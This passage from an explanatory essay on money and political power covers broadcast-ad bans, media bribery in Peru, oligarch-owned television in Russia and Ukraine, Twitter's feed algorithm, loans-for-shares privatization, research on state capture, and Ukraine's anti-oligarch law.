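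The main challenge to the ban led to the European Court of Human Rights' *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). In 2005 a group that campaigns against the use of animals in entertainment tried to buy airtime for a 20-second advertisement showing a girl in chains in a cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared advertisements refused it because the group's aims were mainly political.

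The group accepted a ban around elections but argued that a year-round ban on pressure groups went too far. It said the ban did little to stop rich people, because they could still dominate newspapers and the internet. It also said the ban favored the established parties, which had free broadcasts and whose own MPs had written the law.

The government replied that small groups would do worse without the ban, because richer opponents could answer one advertisement with dozens. If the ban covered only parties, their donors could pay friendly pressure groups to advertise for them. A spending cap on each group wouldn't help much, since a donor could set up more groups. If officials had to decide which causes were too political, the groups they rejected would accuse them of bias.

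The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority gave great weight to Parliament's detailed study of the alternatives and noted that the ban covered only paid political advertisements on television and radio, which left the group free to use other media. O Fathaigh (2013), in *Case Law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK*, points out that the ruling departed substantially from earlier ones, such as a 2001 ruling in favor of a Swiss animal group that wanted to broadcast a similar advertisement. Under the new approach, the court gives less weight to a rule's effect on one group when the general case for the rule is stronger.

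The government's fear of front groups looks reasonable, given how easily American super PACs pass money to each other. But the ruling is harsh for a small charity whose advertisement was very unlikely to distort public debate.

The group could legally show the same advertisement online, where the ban doesn't apply. The majority thought online material had less impact than broadcasting because people choose what to look at. It found no evidence that influence had shifted far enough from broadcasting to the internet to make special rules for broadcasting unnecessary. That reasoning is weaker now that about as many adults get news online (71%) as from television (70%), according to 2024 figures from Ofcom, the British media regulator. Parties' online advertisements count towards their spending limits, but a rich campaigner who buys online advertisements two years before an election faces no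 limit.

The United States has no such ban. Federal law requires broadcasters to sell a reasonable amount of time to federal candidates, and outside groups compete for other slots at market prices. The tracking firm AdImpact counted about $11 billion of political advertising for the 2024 elections, roughly half of it on broadcast television. Baroness Hale called the dominance of American political advertising the "elephant in the room" when the British case reached the House of Lords.

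The American system makes it easier for an unknown candidate to introduce herself, if she can pay. The British system makes her rely more on news coverage, which gives more power to whoever controls the news. A duty of impartiality limits this power on British television but doesn't apply to newspapers.

### Russian television in 1996 and 1999

In Russia in the mid-1990s, two businessmen had great influence over television news. The state owned 51% of ORT, the channel with the largest reach, but Boris Berezovsky led its private shareholders and had the most say over how it was run. Vladimir Gusinsky had founded NTV, the leading private channel, in 1993.

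At the start of 1996, fewer than one Russian in ten supported President Boris Yeltsin for re-election, and the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, was well ahead. Both channels backed Yeltsin as part of a wider bargain between the government and the oligarchs, and NTV's president joined Yeltsin's campaign team without leaving his job. Monitors from the European Institute for the Media found that Yeltsin received 53% of the campaign coverage and Zyuganov 18%. Before the first round, positive reports about Yeltsin outnumbered negative ones by 492, while negative reports about Zyuganov outnumbered positive ones by 313. The channels didn't tell viewers when Yeltsin had a heart attack a week before the second round, which he won by 54% to 40%.

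These figures show how biased the coverage was, but not how many votes it won. They also don't show that the owners had to force this bias on their staff. Many journalists feared that a Communist president would end press freedom, and might have helped Yeltsin without pressure from the owners.

The parliamentary election of December 1999 provides much better evidence of television's effect, because the two channels took opposite sides. ORT promoted Unity, a party the Kremlin had created a few months earlier. NTV criticized the government and covered the opposition more favorably. About three-quarters of Russians could receive NTV, while the rest had only national channels under government influence.

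Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared 1999 election results in areas with and without access to NTV. The channel had inherited most of its transmitters from a Soviet educational channel, so it mostly hadn't chosen where to broadcast. If it had chosen areas where the opposition was already popular, the comparison would be misleading. Among areas with similar populations, earlier votes and other measured characteristics, it was largely a matter of chance which ones received the signal.

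| Outcome in 1999 | Effect of access to NTV (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for the government party | −8.9 |
| Combined vote for the main opposition parties | +6.3 |
| Turnout | −3.8 |

Unity won only 23% of the vote nationally, so an effect of 8.9 points is very large. It equals about 5.5% of registered voters at that election's turnout. A candidate who doubles her spending gains only 1.1% to 2.2%, by the British estimates used earlier.

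The effect was probably so large because Unity was new and voters had few other sources of news. Partisan television has less effect where voters already know the parties and have more choice. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in American towns where cable companies had added the conservative channel Fox News by 2000.

NTV was independent of the government in 1999, but Gusinsky still controlled it. The channel was also private in 1996, when it helped Yeltsin win the election rather than acting as a check on him. It had become a check by 1999, but stopped being one when Gusinsky lost it to a state-controlled company in 2001.

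### What television news cost in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, left detailed records of what it cost to control television news. He bribed politicians, judges and the media, demanded receipts, and filmed the meetings so that he could prove the others were guilty too. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out his prices from 1998 to 2000 and found that he paid a television owner about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician.

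| What he was buying | Typical payment per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| A majority in Congress | $5,000–20,000 per politician | Under $300,000 |
| Favorable judges | $5,000–10,000 per senior judge | About $250,000 |
| News on the main private channels | $500,000–1.5 million per large channel | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for many of them. The figures for payments to channels leave out both favors, such as help with lawsuits, and government advertising, which rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999.

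The owners of Channel 2 signed a contract that gave Montesinos control of its news for $500,000 a month. He could review each day's programs before they aired, and the channel couldn't mention candidates or political issues without his written approval. To make sure the channel complied, he paid in monthly installments and held a letter of credit for the same amount, which he destroyed once the channel had done what he wanted.

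McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos paid the most to remove it. But the size of a bribe also depends on what the recipient will accept. A channel's owner had a valuable business to protect, while a judge's salary might be only a third or half of the bribe. The price of television therefore doesn't prove that it was ten times as important as Congress.

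Montesinos had less bargaining power with television owners than with members of Congress. He needed only a majority of the 120 members, so if one asked for too much, he could approach another. But if four large channels suppressed a story and a fifth broadcast it, most of the country would soon hear it. Each large channel therefore had something close to a veto over what stayed secret, and its owner could demand a high price.

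His downfall supports this explanation. He hadn't bothered to bribe Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast a tape of him paying an opposition congressman $15,000 to change sides, and the government soon collapsed. A small channel with proof of a scandal can do a lot of damage because other people will repeat the story, so audience figures measure an outlet's power to persuade better than its power to expose wrongdoing.

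Montesinos used public money to keep a president in power, but a private buyer would have dealt with the same owners and might have found it cheaper to buy a channel than to bribe one. In December 1999 Montesinos paid about $3.1 million for 27% of Channel 2, which values the whole company at $11.4 million. His monthly payments would have reached $11.4 million in less than two years. The comparison is rough because neither deal took place in an open market.

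### Several oligarchs in Ukraine

Ukraine's television was also owned by very rich men for many years, but no single buyer controlled it. In the mid-2010s, four groups had about three-quarters of the audience.

| Main owner | Main channels | Other business |
|---|---|---|
| Victor Pinchuk | ICTV, STB, Novyi Kanal | Steel pipes |
| Ihor Kolomoisky | 1+1 | Banking, oil |
| Rinat Akhmetov | Ukraina | Coal, steel, electricity |
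| Dmytro Firtash | Inter | Gas, chemicals |

Petro Poroshenko, president from 2014 to 2019, owned a smaller news channel, Channel 5. Many of these channels lost money, and their owners covered the losses from their other businesses. For an oligarch who needed a favorable gas price or protection from prosecutors, covering those losses could be a reasonable expense.

Because the owners were rivals, no president could easily silence all the channels. Kolomoisky's 1+1 broadcast the comedy series in which Volodymyr Zelensky played a president, and supported him when he ran against Poroshenko in 2019. Zelensky won by a wide margin, and his popularity went far beyond one channel, but voters could at least see a challenger whom Poroshenko would have preferred to keep off the air.

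Rivalry between owners protects voters much less on questions where the owners agree. Four industrialists may back four different candidates, yet none may want his channel to investigate how industrialists acquired state property. The owners' shared interests therefore matter as well as their number. Akhmetov gave up his media licenses in 2022, after Ukraine passed a law that made media ownership one of the criteria for classifying someone as an oligarch.

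### The purchase of Twitter

Elon Musk bought the social media platform Twitter, which he later renamed X, for $44 billion in October 2022, and none of that money counted as campaign spending. The price was nearly 100 times the $446 million that, by one count, he gave to political groups in the 2026 midterms.

The net cost of the purchase to Musk is very uncertain. In late 2024 the fund manager Fidelity valued its stake in X at less than a third of what it had paid, which would imply a loss of around $30 billion on the whole platform. A few months later, Musk's AI company xAI acquired X at a valuation of $45 billion including debt, which would imply hardly any loss. Musk controlled both companies, so the second figure is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid.

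X can influence its users by choosing which posts they see, even if it writes no news itself. Users can choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow and a feed that an algorithm selects and orders. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They paid the users to stay on the assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study.

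About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed before the experiment. Within this group, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who didn't.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 |
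| Had a positive view of Zelensky | −7.4 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. Requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed may therefore do little to change the political attitudes of people who have used the algorithm for years.

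The effects of switching the algorithm on are also uncertain. The effect for Republican issues could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with, and it didn't measure votes. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than party loyalties.

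The experiment measures what the algorithm did, which isn't necessarily what Musk wanted. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, before he owned it. But an owner can change the algorithm. In February 2023 the news site Platformer reported that engineers had made Musk's own posts much more visible after a post by President Biden got more views than his. Outsiders would struggle to detect a subtler change, unlike bias in a newspaper, which anyone can read.

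### Judging a country's media

To find out how much of the news one person controls, an observer should start with voters rather than outlets. The economist Andrea Prat has proposed a measure that works roughly like this:

owner's share = average over all voters of (sources he controls ÷ sources the voter uses)

Suppose every voter spends an hour with each news channel they watch. Half watch only one man's channel, while the other half watch his and three others. His channel supplies 100% of the first group's news and 25% of the second's, or 62.5% for the average voter, but it has only 40% of total viewing. Ordinary audience figures understate his power here because the people who watch the most news also have the most alternatives.

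A large share matters less if the owner can't tell his editors what to do. The best evidence of his control is whether coverage changes when the owner or his interests change, as NTV's did between 1996 and 1999. Dismissals are also evidence, as when one Peruvian channel took $50,000 from Montesinos to fire two journalists. But editors who know what the owner wants may do it without being told.

A biased outlet may also just be giving its audience what it likes. Bias the audience likes should be profitable, while bias only the owner likes should cost him money, so profits are one way to tell the two apart. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought The Washington Post for $250 million in 2013. Shortly before the 2024 election, he stopped it from endorsing a candidate for president, and more than 250,000 subscribers reportedly canceled. At an assumed $100 a year each, the cancellations would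 cost the paper $25 million a year in revenue, a loss that a very rich owner can afford.

A public broadcaster gives voters an alternative to privately owned news, provided that politicians don't control it. In Peru, Montesinos controlled the state channel without needing to bribe an owner. The Russian state's majority stake in ORT didn't keep Berezovsky from influencing it. Checking who appoints a broadcaster's managers and who sets its budget is therefore more useful than checking who owns it. Even the BBC, which is fairly independent, relies on the government to set its license fee. American public broadcasters were in a weaker position, and in 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already promised them.

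Rules on ownership can stop one person from acquiring too much of the media. The European Court of Human Rights holds that states must protect a variety of voices in broadcasting, because a dominant owner can put pressure on journalists. In Britain, a company with 20% or more of national newspaper circulation can't own more than 20% of a company that holds a license for ITV, the main commercial channel.

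A government can also use ownership rules against its critics. In 1997, after Peru's Channel 2 reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income, the government stripped its main owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his citizenship. Peruvian law didn't let foreigners own television stations, so he lost control of the channel to shareholders who later took Montesinos's money. An ownership rule is safer if an independent body applies it and the owner can appeal to an honest court.

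Most ownership rules date from before social media. The 20% rule would stop a British newspaper group from buying a large part of ITV, but no similar rule would stop it from buying a social media platform with more users than ITV has viewers. When Musk bought Twitter, American competition authorities reviewed the deal for its effect on competition, not on elections.

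## How wealth bought the state in Russia and Ukraine

Where officials will sell a decree, a tax exemption or a state company, a businessman can get what he wants without persuading voters, as the owner of a television channel still must. Researchers can look for such sales by comparing what the state received for its property with what the property was worth, counting the laws that favor particular companies, and checking whether companies' fortunes change when the government does. Russia and Ukraine offer unusually good evidence of all three, and of how easily a buyer can lose what he has bought.

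### Loans for shares

Russian bankers awarded themselves stakes in state companies through auctions held under a program called loans for shares. In late 1995 a few banks and companies lent the government about $800 million and received shares in 12 large state companies as security. The lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit if the government didn't repay them by September 1996, and it never did.

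The presidential election fell between the two stages. According to Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, many people expected the Communist candidate, Zyuganov, to beat Yeltsin and cancel the deals, probably without compensation. If a stake is worth *V* to its holder when Yeltsin wins and nothing when he loses, then raising Yeltsin's chance of winning by *d* is worth

*d* × *V*

The bankers Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Vladimir Potanin and Boris Berezovsky obtained stakes in the oil companies Yukos and Sibneft and the metals company Norilsk Nickel. Soon after Yeltsin's victory, these stakes were worth about $850 million on the stock market. Raising his chance of winning by 10 percentage points was therefore worth about $85 million to the three men, or 28 times what a candidate could legally spend.

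The program also let the buyers bypass the Duma, the lower house of parliament, which had banned the sale of state shares in oil companies. The government got around the ban by pledging the shares as collateral for loans, so the bankers had to win over only the president and a few ministers.

The organizers then kept competitors out. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won. At other auctions, the organizers disqualified rivals on what looked like technicalities. More than once, a rejected bidder tore open his envelope to show that he had offered tens or hundreds of millions of dollars more than the winner.

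Treisman doubts that Yeltsin needed the loans-for-shares program to win the tycoons' support, since they already had strong reason to fear a Communist president. Gusinsky, the owner of NTV, received no shares and still backed Yeltsin. But in April 1996, after senior officials had discussed repaying the loans, leading businessmen called on all sides to cooperate and met Zyuganov, the Communist candidate. If this was a warning to Yeltsin, the promise of shares may have kept some of his backers from hedging.

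### What the 1996 campaign cost

Each candidate could legally spend up to about $3 million, according to the Belfer Center's *Basic Election Facts* (1996). An individual could give up to $600 and a company up to $60,000, so 50 companies could have paid for an entire legal campaign. There were more than 100 million voters, so the limit came to less than 3 cents per voter, too little to mail each of them a leaflet.

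Yeltsin's campaign ignored the limit. According to the news outlet NeMoskva (2026), Berezovsky, Gusinsky and other tycoons agreed at a meeting in Davos to support him, and campaign money often bypassed the official rules. The campaign sent voters a free anti-Communist newspaper with a print run of 10 million, which alone cost $10 million, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Yeltsin Pulled It Off*. In June 1996, security officers caught two campaign aides leaving the government's headquarters with about $500,000 in cash in a photocopier-paper box, but no court convicted anyone over it.

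Nobody knows the total. The encyclopedia article *Russian presidential election, 1996* gives estimates of $700 million to $2 billion, or 230 to 670 times the limit. These estimates are so far apart that they are little more than guesses, but the newspaper alone cost more than three times the limit.

ACE Project, an online encyclopedia of elections, argues that such unrealistic limits lead every party to falsify its accounts. Democracy.ru makes a similar argument about the even lower limit Russia set later. A higher limit would have made honest accounts possible but wouldn't have restrained the tycoons, because candidates who broke the rules faced hardly any consequences.

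Public money may have mattered more than private money. The International Monetary Fund lent Russia about $10 billion in early 1996, which helped the government pay overdue wages and pensions before that year's presidential election. The central bank also transferred 5 trillion rubles, about $1 billion, to the government. The Moscow Times' *The Elections Financial Fallout* describes the transfer as part of a broader loss of monetary discipline to fund election spending.

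The tycoons may have made a profit on the campaign. Treisman cites the journalist David Hoffman, who reported that they received special deals on cheap government bonds. If a banker paid $75 million for bonds worth $100 million and gave $20 million to the campaign, he would end up $5 million ahead, and taxpayers would have paid for his donation.

Public money also reached later regional campaigns. In *Corruption in Procurement and Shadow Campaign Financing*, Mironov and Zhuravskaya (2013) traced money that left large Russian firms through sham transactions, and found that firms with public contracts secretly helped to finance regional elections.

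### Who gained most from the program

The loans-for-shares program was smaller than commonly believed. Treisman calculates that the shares made up 8% to 10% of the value of Russia's stock market. The main industrial companies of Boris Berezovsky and six other bankers had revenue equal to only about 6% of GDP, although Berezovsky boasted in 1996 that the seven of them controlled half the economy.

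The largest discounts went to "red directors", Soviet-era managers who bought shares in the companies they already ran. The table compares what the state received with the market value of the shares in October 1995.

| Company | Buyer | Stake | Price ($ million) | Market value ($ million) | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Khodorkovsky | 45% | 160 | 291 | 45% |
| Sibneft | Berezovsky | 51% | 107 | 128 | 16% |
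| Norilsk Nickel | Potanin | 38% | 230 | 264 | 13% |
| Surgutneftegaz | Its managers | 40% | 88 | 288 | 69% |
| LUKoil | Its managers | 5% | 41 | 383 | 89% |

The three bankers together paid $185 million less than market value, and the managers paid $542 million less. Surgutneftegaz's buyer also had to pay $227 million of the company's tax arrears, which Treisman leaves out when calculating the discount. Counting them would eliminate the discount on Surgutneftegaz. But LUKoil's managers still saved $342 million, nearly twice as much as the three bankers combined, so his conclusion holds.

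Treisman is less convincing when he argues that most of the discounts were normal. He points out that governments in other emerging markets sold shares in state companies at an average discount of about 34%. A government may have to offer a discount to sell many shares at once, but that doesn't justify rejecting a higher bid. Rejected bids are also better evidence of what the shares could have fetched than prices on a tiny stock market, although some of those bidders may not have had the cash. The October prices also reflected the risk of a Communist victory. By August and September 1996, after Yeltsin had won, the three bankers' combined discount had grown to about $350 million.

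The red directors also gained more from government policy. Their lobbying kept domestic oil and gas prices artificially low in the early 1990s, which let those who controlled production make billions by selling at higher prices. Oleg Soskovets, a former metals manager who became first deputy prime minister, obtained tax exemptions for the metals industry that the economist Anders Åslund valued at about 2% of GDP.

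After the election, Potanin served as a deputy prime minister for about six months, and Berezovsky for about a year as deputy secretary of the Security Council, which advises the president. The Moscow Times' *The Year Big Business Became the State* reports that Norilsk Nickel received tax breaks worth as much as $1 billion in August 1996. That is more than the company's stock market value of about $850 million, so some of the relief may have covered taxes it could never have paid.

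Treisman says he knows of no decision the bankers obtained while in office that the president or prime minister didn't already favor. The bankers also lost important fights. In 1997 the government sold a stake in the telephone company Svyazinvest in an honest auction, and Potanin's group won with a high bid. Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their media to attack the ministers responsible, but the sale went ahead.

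### Measuring state capture

Stories about a few tycoons don't show how common such deals were. In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed about 3,000 firms in 20 post-communist countries. *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture* (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000) reports that influencing laws and decrees accounted for 2.8% of the average firm's bribes in Russia, 2.5% in Ukraine and 8.2% in Slovenia.

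These figures average the share of each firm's bribes that went on influencing laws, so they give a kiosk as much weight as an oil company and don't measure the amounts paid. Slovenia's higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that laws were for sale more often there than in Russia. Suppose 99 shops each pay a fire inspector $100, and one oil company pays $1 million for a decree. The average share spent on influencing laws is then 1%, although the decree accounts for 99% of the money.

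In *Seize the state, seize the day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann built an index from firms' answers about how much they suffer when others buy laws, court rulings or central bank decisions. About a third of firms in both Russia and Ukraine reported a significant effect, and Russia ranked fourth of the 20 countries.

The study distinguishes state capture from influence without payment. Large older firms with ties to the state tended to inherit influence, while newer firms had to buy it. This fits the difference between Russia's red directors and its bankers. Firms that paid for laws performed better, but only in countries where capture was common. Petty bribery brought no such benefit. But fast-growing firms may have had more money for bribes, so the survey can't prove that capture made them grow. Kaufmann's *State Capture Matters* describes more recent work toward a worldwide index, which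 would make this check possible outside the former communist countries.

Laws themselves are another source of evidence, one that doesn't depend on firms' honesty. Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev (2005), in *Laws for Sale*, searched Russian regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 for favors to 978 of the largest firms. They counted tax breaks, subsidies, cheap loans, free state property and similar benefits. A firm's political power was its share of all such favors in its region, and a region's level of capture was how concentrated the favors were. If firm *i* receives a share *s*ᵢ of the favors, a standard measure of concentration is

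sum of *s*ᵢ² over all firms

If a region grants ten favors, the result is 1 when one firm receives them all and 0.2 when five firms receive two each.

Politically powerful firms increased their sales, investment and profits faster than others, and they did better still in regions with more capture. In those regions, firms without connections did worse, small businesses employed a smaller share of workers, and tax collection fell. Slinko and colleagues found no significant effect on overall growth, which suggests that capture mainly moved money from some firms to others.

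The measure counts a small subsidy the same as a huge one and can't show whether anyone paid for a favor. A region with one dominant factory may also help it just to save jobs. A follow-up paper, *State Capture* (Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya 2006), compared the measure for 2000 to 2003 with other indexes of corruption. Its correlation was 0.43 with everyday administrative corruption but only 0.14 with a separate index of state capture, too weak to distinguish from chance.

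Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya also studied a law from the end of 1999 that restricted tax breaks for individual firms. Regions then shifted from tax breaks to subsidies and cheap loans, much as donation limits push donors to other routes, and the total number of favors hardly changed.

A few owners were rich enough to lobby the national government as well. Guriev and Rachinsky traced the ownership of about 1,700 large firms in 2003 and found that 22 private groups controlled 39% of the firms' sales and 42% of their jobs. The ten largest families or groups owned 60% of Russia's stock market, compared with less than 35% in every continental European country.

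The oligarchs' firms also raised their productivity faster than firms with most other Russian owners. Treisman sees this as evidence that the oligarchs managed their companies well. Guriev and Rachinsky agree that they probably did, but warn that political connections may explain part of the advantage, since subsidies or favorable court rulings can make a company look well run.

### Businessmen who run for office

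A businessman who wants a favor can pay a politician for it or win office and grant it himself. In *Businessman Candidates* (2010), Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya argue that he has little reason to run where voters can hold politicians to their promises, because officials there can grant few favors. Where voters can't do this, he can get favors either way, and he runs if winning office costs him less than lobbying whoever else would hold it.

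Suppose a tax exemption is worth $10 million to a businessman. If the governor would demand $5 million for it and a winning campaign costs $3 million, the businessman saves $2 million by becoming governor himself. But when an office offers very large personal gains, professional politicians also compete harder for it and can crowd him out.

Russian elections for regional governor fit this account, since businessmen were more likely to run in regions with less media freedom and less transparent governments. Roman Abramovich, who owned much of Sibneft, became governor of Chukotka in the far northeast in 2000, and a former head of Norilsk Nickel was elected governor of Krasnoyarsk two years later. Regions with free media differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish cause. But it suggests that a parliament or cabinet full of businessmen can mean that voters have little control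 over what officials do for business.

### Seats in Ukraine's parliament

Ukraine's business groups concentrated on parliament. No party won a majority of the 450 seats at an election until 2019, so governments needed the support of several factions, and a businessman who controlled 20 or 30 deputies could sell their support. Ukraine capped presidential candidates' spending, according to ACE Project, but such a cap doesn't cover payments to deputies after an election.

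Businessmen financed parties in return for places on their candidate lists, or ran in districts that each elected one deputy. Ukraine filled up to half the seats in parliament from such districts in 1998, 2002, 2012, 2014 and 2019. Each district had about 160,000 voters, so a rich candidate without a national following could win by repairing schools, giving out food and cultivating local officials.

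In 2002 the bloc that supported President Leonid Kuchma won less than 12% of the party-list vote, half as much as the opposition bloc Our Ukraine. The pro-Kuchma bloc won only 35 seats from the lists, but it won another 66 in the districts. Within weeks, deputies who had run as independents brought its faction to about 175 members. The faction soon split into smaller ones, several tied to particular business groups.

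A seat was also valuable because, until 2020, prosecutors couldn't charge or arrest a deputy without parliament's consent. Suppose a businessman owns companies worth $50 million and faces a 5% chance each year that a rival will use a criminal case to take them. If a seat reduces that chance to 1%, it saves him an average of $2 million a year, even if he never influences a law.

This trade continued after Ukraine abolished the districts. In 2006 and 2007 the country elected every deputy from national party lists, and rich men obtained places on those lists. Rinat Akhmetov, Ukraine's richest man, entered parliament that way. A 2020 electoral code gives voters more say over which candidates on a list win seats, but Ukraine has not yet used it in a parliamentary election because of the war.

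Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 gives some idea of what control of the government was worth to companies. Mass protests forced a rerun of a fraudulent presidential election, and the opposition leader Viktor Yushchenko won. In *The Productivity Consequences of Political Turnover* (2015), Earle and Gehlbach tracked more than 7,000 manufacturing firms before and after the revolution. Over the next three years, firms' productivity in the regions that had supported Yushchenko rose by over 15 percentage points more than in the regions most opposed to him.

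The gains were concentrated among large firms, private firms and government suppliers, which had the most to gain or lose from political favors. Earle and Gehlbach therefore conclude that favoritism was the main cause, rather than new trade or tax policies that happened to suit those regions' economies. The study doesn't show that anyone paid for this treatment, but it suggests that a firm's success depended heavily on whether its region had backed the winner.

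### Why Ukraine's politics stayed competitive

Ukraine's oligarchs had reason to fear a president who was too strong, even one of their own. Suppose four equally rich men each have a one-in-four chance that the next president will be their ally. If he is all-powerful, he gives his ally $2 billion and takes $1 billion from each of the others. Each man's expected result is

(¼ × $2 billion) − (¾ × $1 billion) = −$250 million

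All four would be better off with a president who can't do this to anyone, so they have a reason to finance each other's opponents and to support a strong parliament. In 2004 some rich businessmen, including Petro Poroshenko, backed Yushchenko against Kuchma's chosen successor. By 2014, President Viktor Yanukovych had been enriching a circle around his family at other tycoons' expense. When his security forces killed dozens of protesters that February, many deputies from his own party deserted him, including some with ties to Akhmetov and Firtash.

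The political scientist Lucan Way calls this kind of competition "pluralism by default", because it survives where nobody is strong enough to end it. The oligarchs were only part of the reason nobody could end it in Ukraine. Voters in the east and west wanted different presidents, and hundreds of thousands of people were willing to protest. The state also lacked oil and gas wealth like Russia's, which a president could have used to reward supporters and pay a large security service.

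Russia's tycoons were also rivals, but in 1996 they united behind Boris Yeltsin against a common enemy, the Communists. This helped preserve a very powerful presidency, and the tycoons had no good way to restrain the next president.

### What happened to the buyers

At a meeting in July 2000, a few months into his presidency, Vladimir Putin told business leaders that "you have yourselves formed this very state" (quoted in Hellman and Kaufmann, *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*). He was already using the state against some of them.

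Prosecutors had arrested Gusinsky in June. Officials offered to drop the charges if he sold his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. He signed the agreement and left the country. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Russia had used his detention partly to force the sale, but the ruling didn't give him back NTV.

Khodorkovsky lost much more. Yukos, his oil company, had a market value of about $33 billion by the end of 2003. He had financed opposition parties and publicly criticized official corruption, and police arrested him in October 2003. The tax authorities then demanded more than Yukos could pay. In December 2004 the government auctioned Yukos's main production company for about $9.4 billion to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

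The way the oligarchs had acquired their property made it harder to defend. In a July 2003 poll that Guriev and Rachinsky cite, 88% of Russians said all large fortunes were illegally acquired, and 77% wanted to reconsider at least some privatizations. A prosecutor who went after an oligarch could therefore expect public support, whatever his real motive.

But most of the loans-for-shares buyers kept their wealth. Potanin kept his stake in Norilsk Nickel, and Abramovich sold Sibneft to Gazprom for $13 billion in 2005. Neither had challenged Putin. Independent political power was much less secure than wealth. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya found that regional capture was no lower in Putin's first term, but companies in the loans-for-shares groups lost influence while federally owned companies gained it.

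In Ukraine, Ihor Kolomoisky's downfall was slower. He co-owned PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, which had lent huge sums to companies connected to its owners. The government nationalized it in December 2016 and had to put in more than $5 billion to keep it solvent. A Kyiv court declared the nationalization illegal in April 2019, three days before Volodymyr Zelensky won the presidency with help from Kolomoisky's television channel.

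Kolomoisky did not get PrivatBank back under Zelensky, though he may have expected to. The International Monetary Fund wouldn't lend Ukraine more money without a guarantee that the bank would not be returned, and in May 2020 parliament barred the former owners of nationalized banks from getting them back. Police arrested Kolomoisky in 2023, and in 2025 the High Court in London found him and his partner liable for defrauding PrivatBank of nearly $2 billion. Ukraine's own institutions had failed to hold him to account, and much of the eventual accountability came through foreign lenders and a foreign court.

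### Laws against oligarchs

After Yanukovych fell, Ukraine also tried to make parties less dependent on rich donors. A 2015 law gave parties state funding, required quarterly accounts, and capped annual donations at 400 times the monthly minimum wage for a person and 800 times for a company. One person could therefore give as much in a year as a minimum-wage worker would earn in 33 years. The law also didn't limit what oligarchs spent on running television channels. Many parties stopped filing accounts in 2020, when parliament relaxed the rules during the pandemic, and regular reporting resumed only in 2024.

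In 2021 Ukraine adopted a law aimed at the oligarchs themselves. A person counts as an oligarch if he meets at least three of four criteria:

- He takes part in politics.
- He has significant influence over the media.
- He controls a monopoly.
- He owns assets worth more than a million times the official subsistence minimum, or roughly $80 million to $90 million.

Anyone on Ukraine's register of oligarchs can't finance parties or buy state property in large privatizations, and officials have to report their contacts with them. The National Security and Defense Council, which the president chairs, decides who goes on it.

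The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommended in 2023 that Ukraine not implement the law. It objected that the criteria were vague, that those named had too little legal protection, and that a president could use the register against his opponents. Poroshenko, for example, was rich, took part in politics and had media interests, but he was also Zelensky's main rival. The commission recommended stronger competition law, party-finance rules and anti-corruption bodies that would apply to everyone.

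Supporters of the law could reply that such reforms take years and that oligarchs can block them in the meantime. The threat of registration also helped persuade Akhmetov to give up his media licenses. But the risk of abuse was real. In February 2025 Zelensky approved the same council's decision to sanction Poroshenko and Kolomoisky, without first proving a case against them in court.

In early 2026 Ukraine was still under martial law. It had not set up the register, and its last parliamentary election had been in 2019. War damage and the loss of their television channels had greatly weakened the old oligarchs, but people close to the president could still try to profit from the state. In July 2025 parliament voted to put the independent anti-corruption bureau and its prosecutors under the prosecutor general. Within ten days, after protests at home and pressure from the European Union, it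 reversed the decision. That November the bureau accused one of Zelensky's former business partners of leading a scheme that took about $100 million in kickbacks from contractors to the state nuclear company.

### Cheap to buy, easy to lose

The purchase price of power can make weak institutions look like a better bargain than they are. If a favor costs *C* and the buyer has a constant chance *h* of losing it each year, he can expect to keep it for 1/*h* years, so

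cost per expected year = *C* × *h*

Suppose a mining license costs $1 million in bribes where courts are weak, and its holder has a 25% chance of losing it each year. A similar license costs $5 million in lobbying where courts are strong, and the annual risk is 5%. The first license would last four years on average and the second 20, so both cost $250,000 per expected year. The system with weak courts is still more attractive to someone who wants a quick profit or can't raise $5 million.

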